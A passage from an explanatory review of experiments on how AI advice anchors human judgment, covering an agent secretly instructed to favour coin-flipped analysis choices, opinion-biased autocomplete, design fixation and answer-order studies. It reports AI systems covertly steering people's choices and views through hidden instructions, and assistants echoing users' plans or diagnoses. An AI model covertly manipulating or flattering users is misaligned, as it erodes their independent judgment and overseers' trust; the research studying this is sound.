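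- **Weighting:** counting each farm equally, or in proportion to its production

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, unknown to the analysts, to make an honest case for that option, leave the data alone and back down if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the figure was 92 percent for the outcome, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the comparison and 81 for the farms covered. The 86 percent includes analysts who would have picked the agent's option anyway, so Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared analysts whose agents favoured opposite options. They found that the agent's preference raised the share choosing an option by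 72 percentage points. Provided nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, about 72 percent of the choices would have been different if the coin toss had given the agent the opposite preference.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for one of the options. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6 percent when it agreed with them. The 6 percent roughly shows how often people abandon a choice for other reasons, so the agent's disagreement probably caused most of the switching. That baseline may be slightly too low, because the agent's support could have discouraged some analysts from reconsidering.

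These figures also suggest that people without a stated view were easier to influence. Since the coin made agreement and disagreement equally likely, analysts with a stated view must have chosen the agent's option about 77 percent of the time, midway between 94 and 60. The average for all choices was 86 percent, so analysts without a stated view must have chosen the agent's option more than 86 percent of the time. According to Obozrevatel's account, experts often form their views during an analysis, and by then the agent may already have argued for an option.

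The agent had less direct influence on the analysts' final recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expanding the programme. When it did, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.069 for this effect in the main analysis. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give about 0.14, so chance could explain the difference.

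By that stage, though, the analysts had a numerical estimate and a threshold for judging it, and the agent had already influenced how they calculated the estimate. If the programme led farmers to spend more on fertiliser, for instance, yield per hectare could rise while yield relative to costs stayed the same. The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that an agent can steer a conclusion without arguing for it, but Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

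### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent ever mentioned the agent. Those who didn't mention it weren't necessarily hiding something. Someone asked why they compared changes over time will naturally give a statistical reason, and an expert may have already known the standard arguments. But a manager who read only the justifications would have seen little sign of the agent's part in them.

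Fifty-two percent of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who credited the agent more. According to Mediafax, confidence was also similar among analysts who had followed the agent closely and those who hadn't. An employer therefore can't identify the analysts who were influenced by asking how independent or confident they feel.

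TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's judgment. That is fair, since both options were defensible and choosing the agent's wasn't in itself a mistake. But most of the analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way, so the advice to the cooperative would have depended heavily on chance. With an ordinary agent, the preference would come from the model's training instead. Several research teams using the same model might then make the same choices and treat their matching results as independent confirmation, which is again the problem of shared mistakes.

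The effect may not be as large in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their influence, and they tested only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent without such instructions might describe both options or have only a slight preference. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration can't explain an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason for caution about the final recommendation.

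Eleven other analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used one. Six of the eleven made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. The eleven were less experienced on average and had chosen their own group, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. Following the agent may still have made the analyses sounder, while also making them depend on its preferences.

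### Why people resist some contradictions and accept others

The psychologists favoured recommendations that matched their own judgment, while Anthropic's analysts usually gave in when the agent disagreed. Both findings can hold, because people can prefer advice that agrees with them and still usually change their minds when it contradicts them. The analysts ended up with the agent's option 94 percent of the time when it agreed with them and 60 percent of the time when it didn't.

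The strength of the first view probably explains part of the difference. A psychologist who has assessed a patient has reasons for the judgment and may have become attached to it. An analyst who mentions a slight preference for counting farms equally has much less to defend. The studies would be easier to compare if participants had said how sure they were before seeing the advice.

The agent also gave reasons, whereas the GPs' risk calculator gave only a percentage. A GP who disagrees with the percentage has to guess how the algorithm reached it and can suppose that it missed something, while an analyst who hears a sound argument for the other option has to find a counterargument or concede the point. The repeated talking points suggest that the arguments mattered, but the agent gave every analyst reasons, so the experiment can't show how many would have followed its choice without them.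 Researchers could test this by having the agent explain its choice to a random half of the analysts and only state it to the rest.

The agent's perceived competence may matter too. By the time it recommended a method, the analysts had watched it write working code, which may be more persuasive than an accuracy figure. Accuracy figures and background information made little difference to the GPs or in the experiment with faces. But the ability to code is poor evidence that the agent has chosen the right outcome to measure.

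Expertise helps people most when there is a mistake to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Anthropic's analysts could have examined every line of code just as carefully and still followed the agent's preferences, because neither option was an error.

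Unlike a professional's own assessment, a stereotype doesn't require examining the case. People may also suppress a stereotype when they know others are watching for discrimination, as the Dutch civil servants perhaps did. People have no similar reason to hide a preference for yield per hectare. An office that handles benefits or parole should therefore check how often staff follow recommendations that match their first answer, and also whether they follow the same recommendation equally often for different groups.

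Finally, people can reject an AI's conclusion and keep most of its work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied security analysts who used an AI companion to draft reports on possible cyberattacks. They adopted its recommendation in 72 of 108 cases. Analysts who deleted the recommendation still kept a median of 94.2 percent of the draft, almost as much as the 97.2 percent kept by those who accepted it. When the analyst's verdict on the alert directly conflicted with the AI's, the median fell to 67.9 percent, compared with 97.4 percent when the verdicts matched. Measuring reliance by the amount of copied text would therefore count many of these analysts as following the AI, even though they had rejected its conclusion.

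## Checking writing, opinions and ideas made with language models

A valuer has to describe a house as well as price it. Suppose the software drafts the sentence "The property has a modern kitchen and a generous garden." The valuer sees nothing wrong with it, adds a line about the roof and never mentions the damp cellar. Every statement in the report is true, and nobody will be able to detect the omission from the sale price, but the client may learn less than if the valuer had written the description from scratch.

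When the AI's answer is text, the anchor can be a suggested phrase, a position on an issue, an outline or an example that narrows what the person considers next. The explanations for numerical anchoring roughly apply here too. A writer may edit a draft only until it seems acceptable, much as someone may stop adjusting a number at the first plausible value. The draft may also bring ideas that fit it to mind more readily than ideas that don't, as selective accessibility would predict. And the writer may answer the easier question "Is this sentence all right?" instead of "What do I want to say?"

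### Why similar text is weak evidence of anchoring

To measure how alike two texts are, researchers usually have software turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are the two lists, then:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the lists. The answer is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Researchers can compare each person's text with the AI's suggestion, or compare everyone's texts with each other to see how much they vary. To measure opinions, researchers need to ask a separate question after the writing, since people can write a sentence without believing it.

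A text can score high for similarity to AI output even if AI didn't influence its writer. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories access to AI story ideas. Stories by writers without access still scored 82.85 out of 100 for similarity to AI ideas on the same topic. A similarity score is only useful when compared with the scores of texts written without AI.

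AI users could score higher than that for several reasons. They may have copied the AI's words without thinking differently, accepted them to save typing, or found its argument convincing. Or the suggestion may have anchored them by narrowing what came to mind. Different comparisons help to separate these explanations.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| People who saw suggestions but used none of the words, against people without AI | An influence beyond copying |
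| People who can accept text with one key, against people who have to retype it | An influence of saved effort |
| Arguments suggested during writing, against the same arguments in a list | An influence beyond the arguments themselves |
| A suggestion without reasons, such as the name of a food, against no suggestion | An influence that doesn't need an argument |
| Similarity to the suggestion a writer saw, against similarity to one that another writer saw | The pull of that suggestion, apart from the AI's general style |

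The first comparison needs some care because people choose whether to use the AI's words, and those who refuse may have held different views from the start.

### Opinions after writing with a one-sided assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, a model that is now very old, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

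Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a later survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

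The two groups with assistants therefore ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, less than the corrected figure of 0.62 for high and low anchors in legal experiments. The essays moved more than the opinions did, by about 0.5 standard deviations for each assistant. Judging an assistant's influence from the essays alone would have overestimated how far it changed people's minds.

Copying and saved effort explain part of the difference in the essays. On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, accepted 11.5 percent whole, and wrote the rest partly with suggested text. The assistant's effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, so Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience can't be the whole explanation. The comparison by time is limited, though,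 because accepting ready-made sentences also makes people finish sooner.

The researchers didn't ask people for their opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Instead, they asked at the end what people had believed beforehand. These recollections had also shifted towards the assistant's side, by 14 percent of a standard deviation.

Why the opinions changed is less clear. The assistant affected what people wrote from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence against persuasion by argument, which they would expect to build up gradually, but one good argument at the start could persuade someone at once. They also suggest that people without firm views may infer their opinion from what they have just written. If so, a writer who used none of the assistant's words should be less affected.

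Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later found an effect even in such writers. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in their two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others received AI suggestions biased towards one side. Everyone then rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side, which is about a quarter of the distance from the middle of the scale to either end.

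PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that about 30 percent of participants accepted no suggested words, but their views still shifted. They can't have shifted by copying the AI's words or by inferring their opinion from having written them. People who refuse suggestions probably disagree with the AI more than average, since participants with opposing views accepted fewer suggestions in the 2023 experiment. If so, that disagreement should have made the measured shift smaller, which makes the result more convincing.

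Participants could still have found the suggestions persuasive. When one typed "In my view", for example, the AI continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. PsyPost reports that autocomplete had more effect than a static list. If the list contained the same arguments, seeing them mid-sentence must also have had an effect. This is the most useful comparison in the opinion studies, although people may have read the list less carefully.

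Warnings didn't remove the effect. Science News describes one warning as a disclaimer like those chatbots already display. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says the team also told people, before or after the task, that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A general warning doesn't tell a writer which argument is missing, so even someone who believed it might not know how to correct their opinion.

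### A conversation that left donations unchanged

The experiments above measured what people wrote or said they believed. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Of the 572 participants, 423 decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and the others served as advisers. Some of the 423 first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, others discussed it with one of the advisers, and the rest decided alone.

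Donations averaged £25.80 after a conversation with the AI, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But people rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, and said it had changed their minds slightly more.

The result is only weak evidence that the AI had no influence. The reported statistics are compatible with the AI having lowered the average donation by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or having raised it by about £1. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if the AI had no effect as under the alternative Maier and colleagues tested.

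More importantly, the AI had no fixed position for people to move towards. It named an amount in 64 percent of its conversations. Those amounts averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. If people who would have given £30.40 moved halfway to the AI's figure whenever it named one, the average donation would rise by only about £2. The experiment was too small to detect such a change reliably.

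The participants may also have influenced the AI's advice. When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it suggested giving far less, and 87 percent of the AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47 percent of the human advisers. An adviser that adapts to each person's plan can make individuals more confident that they were right without changing the group average, though in this study confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

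The donation study therefore doesn't contradict the opinion studies, where hidden instructions made the assistant favor one side. To test for anchoring on donations, researchers could randomly assign people to get an AI suggestion of either £20 or £60. If the two groups then gave £26 and £38 on average, the anchoring index would be (38 − 26) / (60 − 20), or 0.3. If the AI gave no reasons for the amount, persuasion by argument would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

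### Autocomplete and writing that becomes more alike

Even without hidden instructions, an assistant suggests some words and examples more often than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants in each country received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

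AI suggestions raised the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54. They also made essays within each country more alike. To find out which group had moved toward the other, the researchers compared AI-assisted essays from one country with unassisted essays from the other. Indian writers with AI moved closer to the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans with AI moved closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

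Copying must account for some of this. About 53 percent of the text in the AI-assisted Indian essays, and 42 percent in the American ones, came from the suggestions. Two people who each take half their text from the same model will probably write more similar essays, even if they were thinking about different things. The researchers logged every accepted suggestion, so a stricter test could compare only the words that people typed themselves. Those words still have to fit the AI's sentences, but if they also became more similar, that would be better evidence that the suggestions had changed what people thought of.

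The result is also less certain than the statistical tests indicate. The 0.48 is an average over 2,784 pairs of essays, which the analysis treated as separate observations although they came from only 53 people.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether better grammar could explain the convergence. Grammatical errors fell by similar amounts in both countries, so correcting the Indian writers' English was probably not the main cause. They also trained software to guess which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 91 to 84 percent when the writers had used AI, and from 83 to 60 percent for the emails alone. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55 percent of the AI-assisted emails, so the software could detect little difference between the two countries' emails. But leave requests contain many stock phrases, which the AI often supplied, so the emails may again have become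 more alike largely because writers copied its suggestions.

A suggested food is closer to a pure anchor, because its name contains no argument. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI chose sushi, and none of those without AI did. This difference could be chance, because if three of the 60 would have chosen sushi anyway, all three would have been in the AI group about one time in five. The AI's first celebrity suggestion was nearly always Western, and no Indian participant ended up writing about the first person it suggested. They apparently had little trouble rejecting a wrong name.

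Missing details may be harder to notice. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while one writing with AI mentioned "happiness and warmth", gifts and family gatherings. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often such details were lost. An employer could test for this using closed cases. The software would start half the valuers' reports, chosen at random, with the kitchen and the other half with the cellar. The employer would then count how many reports in each group mention the damp in sentences the valuers wrote themselves. A difference between the groups would reveal omissions that a similarity score might miss.

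### Design fixation

Designers called this problem design fixation long before language models existed. It means sticking to existing ideas or examples in a way that limits the search for new ones. In Jansson and Smith's experiments, some people received only a design problem, while others also saw an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example made designs more similar to it. Fixation can make people copy a feature that doesn't suit the task.

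Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether AI images help people escape from an example. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. All of them saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked without further help, twenty could search Google for images and twenty could generate images with Midjourney. Two raters counted the features that each sketch shared with the example:

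design fixation score = features repeated from the example / 14

Based on the statistical model's estimates, a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 features when people worked without help, 4.6 when they had image search and 4.9 when they had Midjourney. Both tools therefore seem to have increased fixation. The difference between them is too small to show that generated images cause more fixation than ordinary ones, so it gives little reason to switch from Midjourney back to Google.

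The evidence on the number and variety of ideas is less clear. People with Midjourney produced fewer sketches on average and covered fewer types of design, but the data are also consistent with no difference in either. Their ideas were slightly less original. A typical sketch by someone using Midjourney resembled ideas from about 10 of the 59 other participants, compared with about 8 for someone working alone.

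The fixation score measured how closely sketches followed the researchers' example, which everyone saw. People who used the AI saw its images as well. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that people became fixated while writing their prompts as well as while looking at the results. Someone who has just seen a round robot with antennae may ask Midjourney for one and get four more. In other cases, people's fixation shifted from the example to the AI's images. The score doesn't capture this shift, because a sketch copied from a Midjourney image scores low if it has none of the example's 14 features.

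People probably weren't persuaded by argument here, since a picture of a robot contains no argument. They also drew every sketch by hand, so they couldn't accept an image with a single keypress, although copying may still take less effort than inventing. The experiment therefore separates anchoring from convenience and persuasion better than the writing studies do. It can't show whether people copied the features on purpose, for instance because they thought the example showed what the client wanted.

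### Better stories that resemble one another

Following an example can also improve the work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI help. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

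Access to one AI idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4 percent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 percent. Usefulness ratings, which included how suitable the story was for its readers and how likely a publisher would be to develop it, rose by 3.7 percent with one idea and 9.0 percent with five. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, and the AI ideas made little difference for the highest scorers.

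At the same time, stories by people with access to AI ideas were more similar to each other. The increase was about a tenth of the full range of similarity scores among stories written alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. The narrower range may matter less to a company that needs one good product description than to one that asks ten employees for ideas and wants ten different answers.

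The stories were also about 5 percent closer to the AI's ideas, and Doshi and Hauser say that writers were anchored on them "to some extent". They compared each story by a writer who had requested an idea with the first idea that writer received, and each story written alone with a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. A more precise test would also compare each AI-assisted story with an idea that a different writer had received. If the story was equally close to both ideas, the writer had probably picked up something common to the model's ideas, such as a typical kind of plot, and the particular idea would have mattered less.

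Even if writers clearly favoured the AI's idea, they may still have thought of others. They asked for a starting idea and may have liked the one they got. The experiment also offered no reward for a better or more original story, so using the first workable idea was a sensible way to save effort. Researchers could ask writers to list every plot they considered, to see whether they chose the AI's over others. Those who list only the AI's plot may have been anchored.

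### Whether to think alone before using the model

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. This habit is reasonable, but none of the experiments described above compared people who thought alone first with people who had AI help from the start, so they can't show whether it preserves variety. The donation study recorded people's plans before the conversation, but it did this in both groups with advisers, and it measured amounts of money.

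Older design research suggests that timing may matter. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite findings that the point at which people see an example can change how strongly they fixate on it, and that short breaks can help them stop fixating.

There is a further reason to write first when working with text, because a language model's suggestion depends on what the person has already written. Valuation software, by contrast, would display 360,000 whether the valuer looked before or after making an estimate. In Agarwal and colleagues' preliminary tests, the model defaulted to Western suggestions but adapted when the preceding text had an Indian context. Jakesch and colleagues found that their assistant began to follow writers who argued strongly against the view it was set up to promote, and they had to insert an extra hidden instruction to stop it. Writing first could therefore preserve variety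 by giving the model different starting points, as well as by giving the writer time to think.

However, like the personalised assistants described earlier, the model may reinforce a writer's mistakes. For example, if a valuer begins by describing the kitchen, the model may suggest more sentences about it.

An employer could test the habit of working alone before using AI by giving three groups the same total time, say 30 minutes, to propose uses for an empty building. One group works alone, another has the AI from the start, and the third works alone for ten minutes before getting access to it. The employer should compare only the final proposals. Counting every idea in people's notes would make the third group look varied even if everyone in it abandoned the ideas they wrote before using the AI and adopted the model's.

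## Choosing whether the person or the AI answers first

Several experiments on judgments, unlike those on writing, have compared answering before seeing the AI's answer with answering after. A valuer who enters 300,000 before seeing the software's 360,000 can compare the two figures, but may also want to defend 300,000 because it is already on the form. Asking people to answer first can therefore protect them from bad advice, but it can also make them reject good advice.

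### Four ways to order the work

An employer who wants to use valuation software can choose between four procedures:

- **AI-first:** The valuer opens the file, sees the software's 360,000, then studies the house and confirms or changes the figure.
- **Both at once:** The figure appears beside the photographs and recent sales. This is a form of AI-first work, but a disciplined valuer can study the photographs before looking at the figure.
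- **Person-first with revision:** The valuer studies the file, enters 300,000, sees 360,000 and then enters a final figure.
- **AI on request:** The figure stays hidden until the valuer presses a button, which may be before or after forming an opinion, or never.

AI-first systems often include a button for confirming the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the estimate, then confirm or modify it, and they disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. Such agreement doesn't prove that the estimate influenced them, and modifying an estimate takes more work than confirming it because a second person has to approve the change.

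A button that shows the AI's answer on request protects only the people who don't press it. In the film experiments described earlier, people who could consult the AI did about as badly as people who saw its wrong answers automatically. People probably ask mostly when they are unsure, which is when they have the least to compare the AI's answer with.

### How a first answer helps when the AI is wrong

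Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where participants had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. According to Agudo and colleagues' summary, when the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less often than people who saw it first. No group avoided the AI's errors completely. Introzzi adds in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), that overall accuracy didn't differ between answering first, waiting for a slow AI and asking for its answer.

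The clearest evidence for having the person answer first comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to answer before seeing an AI recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. The main analysis covered the 218 who passed checks for attention and speed.

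Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. Six of the recommendations were right and six were wrong but plausible. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong recommendation was to call on students at random, on the reasoning that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

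When the recommendation was wrong, the person-first trainees got 53.5 percent of the answers right, compared with 37.3 percent for the AI-first trainees. The person-first trainees also copied both parts of the wrong recommendation less often, in 25.8 percent of cases compared with 46.8 percent. In these cases, the person-first group did about as well as the group without AI, while the AI-first group did worse.

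When the recommendation was correct, the person-first trainees got 65.2 percent right and the AI-first trainees 66.2 percent. Chance could explain this difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of order. Within the margin of error, the person-first group could be anywhere from about 12 points less accurate to about 3 points more accurate.

The trainees who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation sometimes changed their answers afterward. Yan reports that they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5 percent of the cases where it was right. If their first answers were equally accurate in both sets of cases, they gave up between 16 and 23 percent of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected between 36 and 54 percent of their wrong answers after right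 advice.

Yan didn't register the analysis plan in advance, and the researcher who assigned trainees to groups had no procedure for concealing the assignments. Only the AI-first trainees received a prompt to reread the scenario before their final answer. If anything, that prompt should have helped them catch mistakes.

### Comparing final answers about guilt

Agudo and colleagues also conclude that wrong AI advice does more harm when people see it before making their own judgment, but their experiments support a narrower claim. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged whether each defendant's probability of guilt was low, medium or high. The supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third, where its answer contradicted the witness statements.

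The AI-first group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a final judgment without the AI's answer on the screen. The person-first group did the same two steps in reverse order. This table shows how many people answered correctly in the case the AI got wrong.

| Judgment | Person-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI's answer on the screen | 66% (before seeing it) | 37% (after seeing it) |
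| With the AI's wrong answer on the screen | 43% | 34% |

The 29-point gap in the top row, which Agudo and colleagues emphasise, is between people who had received bad advice and people who hadn't, because the person-first group hadn't yet seen the AI's wrong answer. In the bottom row, where both groups could see the wrong answer, the gap is small enough to be due to chance. So is the gap between the groups' final answers, 43 and 37 percent.

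The person-first group's accuracy fell by 23 points after the AI contradicted them. Only 10 of its 74 members adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 gave "medium" as their final answer. Many had apparently moved partway towards the AI, so an employer who counted only people who adopted the AI's exact answer would have missed most of the harm.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. With the AI's wrong answers on the screen, 31 percent of the person-first group and 30 percent of the AI-first group judged all three misleading cases correctly.

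In this experiment, people also rated guilt from 0 to 100 without the AI's answer on the screen. When the statements pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong answer and 28 among people who had. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Right answers from the AI shifted the averages by only 2 to 4 points, and Agudo and colleagues suggest that correct support may be less beneficial than it seems.

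Right answers made less difference because the clear witness statements had already brought people close to the correct end of the scale, not because people gave them less weight. If "high" from the AI means 100 and "low" means 0, wrong answers moved people 11 to 12 percent of the way to the AI's position, and right answers moved them 11 to 16 percent. On harder cases, right answers would have had more room to help.

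### How a first answer can keep people from good advice

*Who Goes First?* shows the opposite risk in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it.

The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's output. They kept their own answer in about 95 percent of disagreements. The AI was correct on about 94 percent of all findings and the radiologists on about 90 percent, which implies the AI was correct in about two-thirds of the disagreements. The radiologists would therefore have made fewer mistakes by switching more often.

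They may have left their first answers alone because reopening a finished form with 33 entries takes effort, not because they were defending those answers. The British GPs described earlier had to retype their answer even to keep it, and they changed theirs far more often. The two tasks differ in other ways, but an employer who wants people to reconsider should probably make them re-enter every answer.

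The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more often. The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60 percent. The AI-first radiologists reported 20 percent of the findings just below that threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. In the person-first group, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. Because that group rarely revised anything, most of its 15-point jump probably came from differences in the X-rays themselves. The AI-first group's jump was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the triangle's influence than the full 28-point jump.

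That influence helped or harmed depending on whether the AI was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-first group was 96 percent accurate when the AI was right and 62 percent accurate when it was wrong. The person-first group's figures were 94 and 66 percent. With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain, but they fit the idea that seeing the AI's answer first draws people towards it, whether it is right or wrong.

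A larger medical trial also gives some support to showing good advice early. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 American doctors on up to six written cases each, with help from a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first averaged 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after consulting the AI. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could be due to chance.

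The AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. This result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated cases as independent although each doctor completed about four. Everett and colleagues didn't separate cases by whether the AI was right. The AI alone scored at least as well on average as the doctors who used it, so the trial mostly shows what happens when the AI's advice is good. Even so, among doctors who answered first, scores on these decisions fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI and rose in 52.

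Early advice can also help people who react too little to new information, a tendency psychologists call conservatism bias. An investor with this bias might barely change a company's valuation after a surprising earnings report. In *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, a University of Georgia master's thesis, Joaquin (2023) gave some participants accurate AI advice before an investment judgment, some after a first estimate, and some not at all. Those who received advice first underreacted less than both other groups. Those who received it after a first estimate showed no statistically significant improvement over those without advice.

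This is what we'd expect if people anchor on their own estimate. An investor who has reacted too little to the earnings report may then also move too little towards the advice. But all the advice was accurate, so the experiment didn't test the effect of early wrong advice.

### Experiments in which the order made little difference

Introzzi tested the two orders on a task similar to the valuer's. Participants in the United Kingdom used photographs and descriptions to estimate the asking prices of London properties. They valued 20 properties alone, 20 with an estimate from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beside the photographs, and 20 by giving their own estimate before seeing Gemini's. Both orders improved accuracy by a similar amount, and people relied on the AI to a similar degree. Introzzi had expected people to be more accurate and stay closer to Gemini's estimate when they saw it from the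 start.

One possible reason is that people who see everything at once can still study the photographs first. If many did so, the two procedures differed less in practice than in design. Tejeda and colleagues (2022), who developed a way to infer how much people rely on an AI when they haven't recorded a first answer, also found that people relied on the AI to a similar degree in both orders.

Seeing advice first can even push people away from it. Joaquin describes experiments by Rader and colleagues (2015) in which people who saw typical, sensible advice before estimating ended up further from it than people who estimated first and then revised. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who see a figure first decide whether the true answer is higher or lower, then move in that direction. The effect was stronger among people who lacked confidence in the advice. A valuer who sees 360,000 and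 thinks "surely lower" could end up further from a good figure than one who estimated first.

These results are consistent with the trainee-teacher experiment, because most of them involve AI advice that was usually good. But they suggest that an employer shouldn't assume having people answer first always reduces the AI's influence.

### When the AI's answer shifts towards the person's

Having the person answer first creates another problem if the AI receives that answer before producing its own. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors in the person-first group pasted their diagnoses into the AI system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's assessment.

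After noticing that the AI's answers seemed to follow the doctors', the researchers compared 29 cases from each group, matched by patient description. They checked how often the AI's list of five diagnoses included all three that a doctor in the person-first group had proposed. This happened in 48 percent of the cases where the AI had received the doctor's list and in 3 percent of those where it had not. Recommended next steps fully overlapped in 52 percent of the first set of cases and 24 percent of the second.

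The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and it covers only 58 cases, but the difference for diagnoses is large. This means the AI's apparent agreement was weaker evidence that the doctor was right. It also left less room for new diagnoses, because if a doctor's three diagnoses fill three of the five places on the AI's list, the AI can suggest only two that the doctor hadn't considered.

An employer can avoid this and still have the person answer first. The software can generate the AI's answer from the case file alone, store it, and show it after the person has answered. Telling the AI to ignore the person's opinion is less reliable, as this trial shows.

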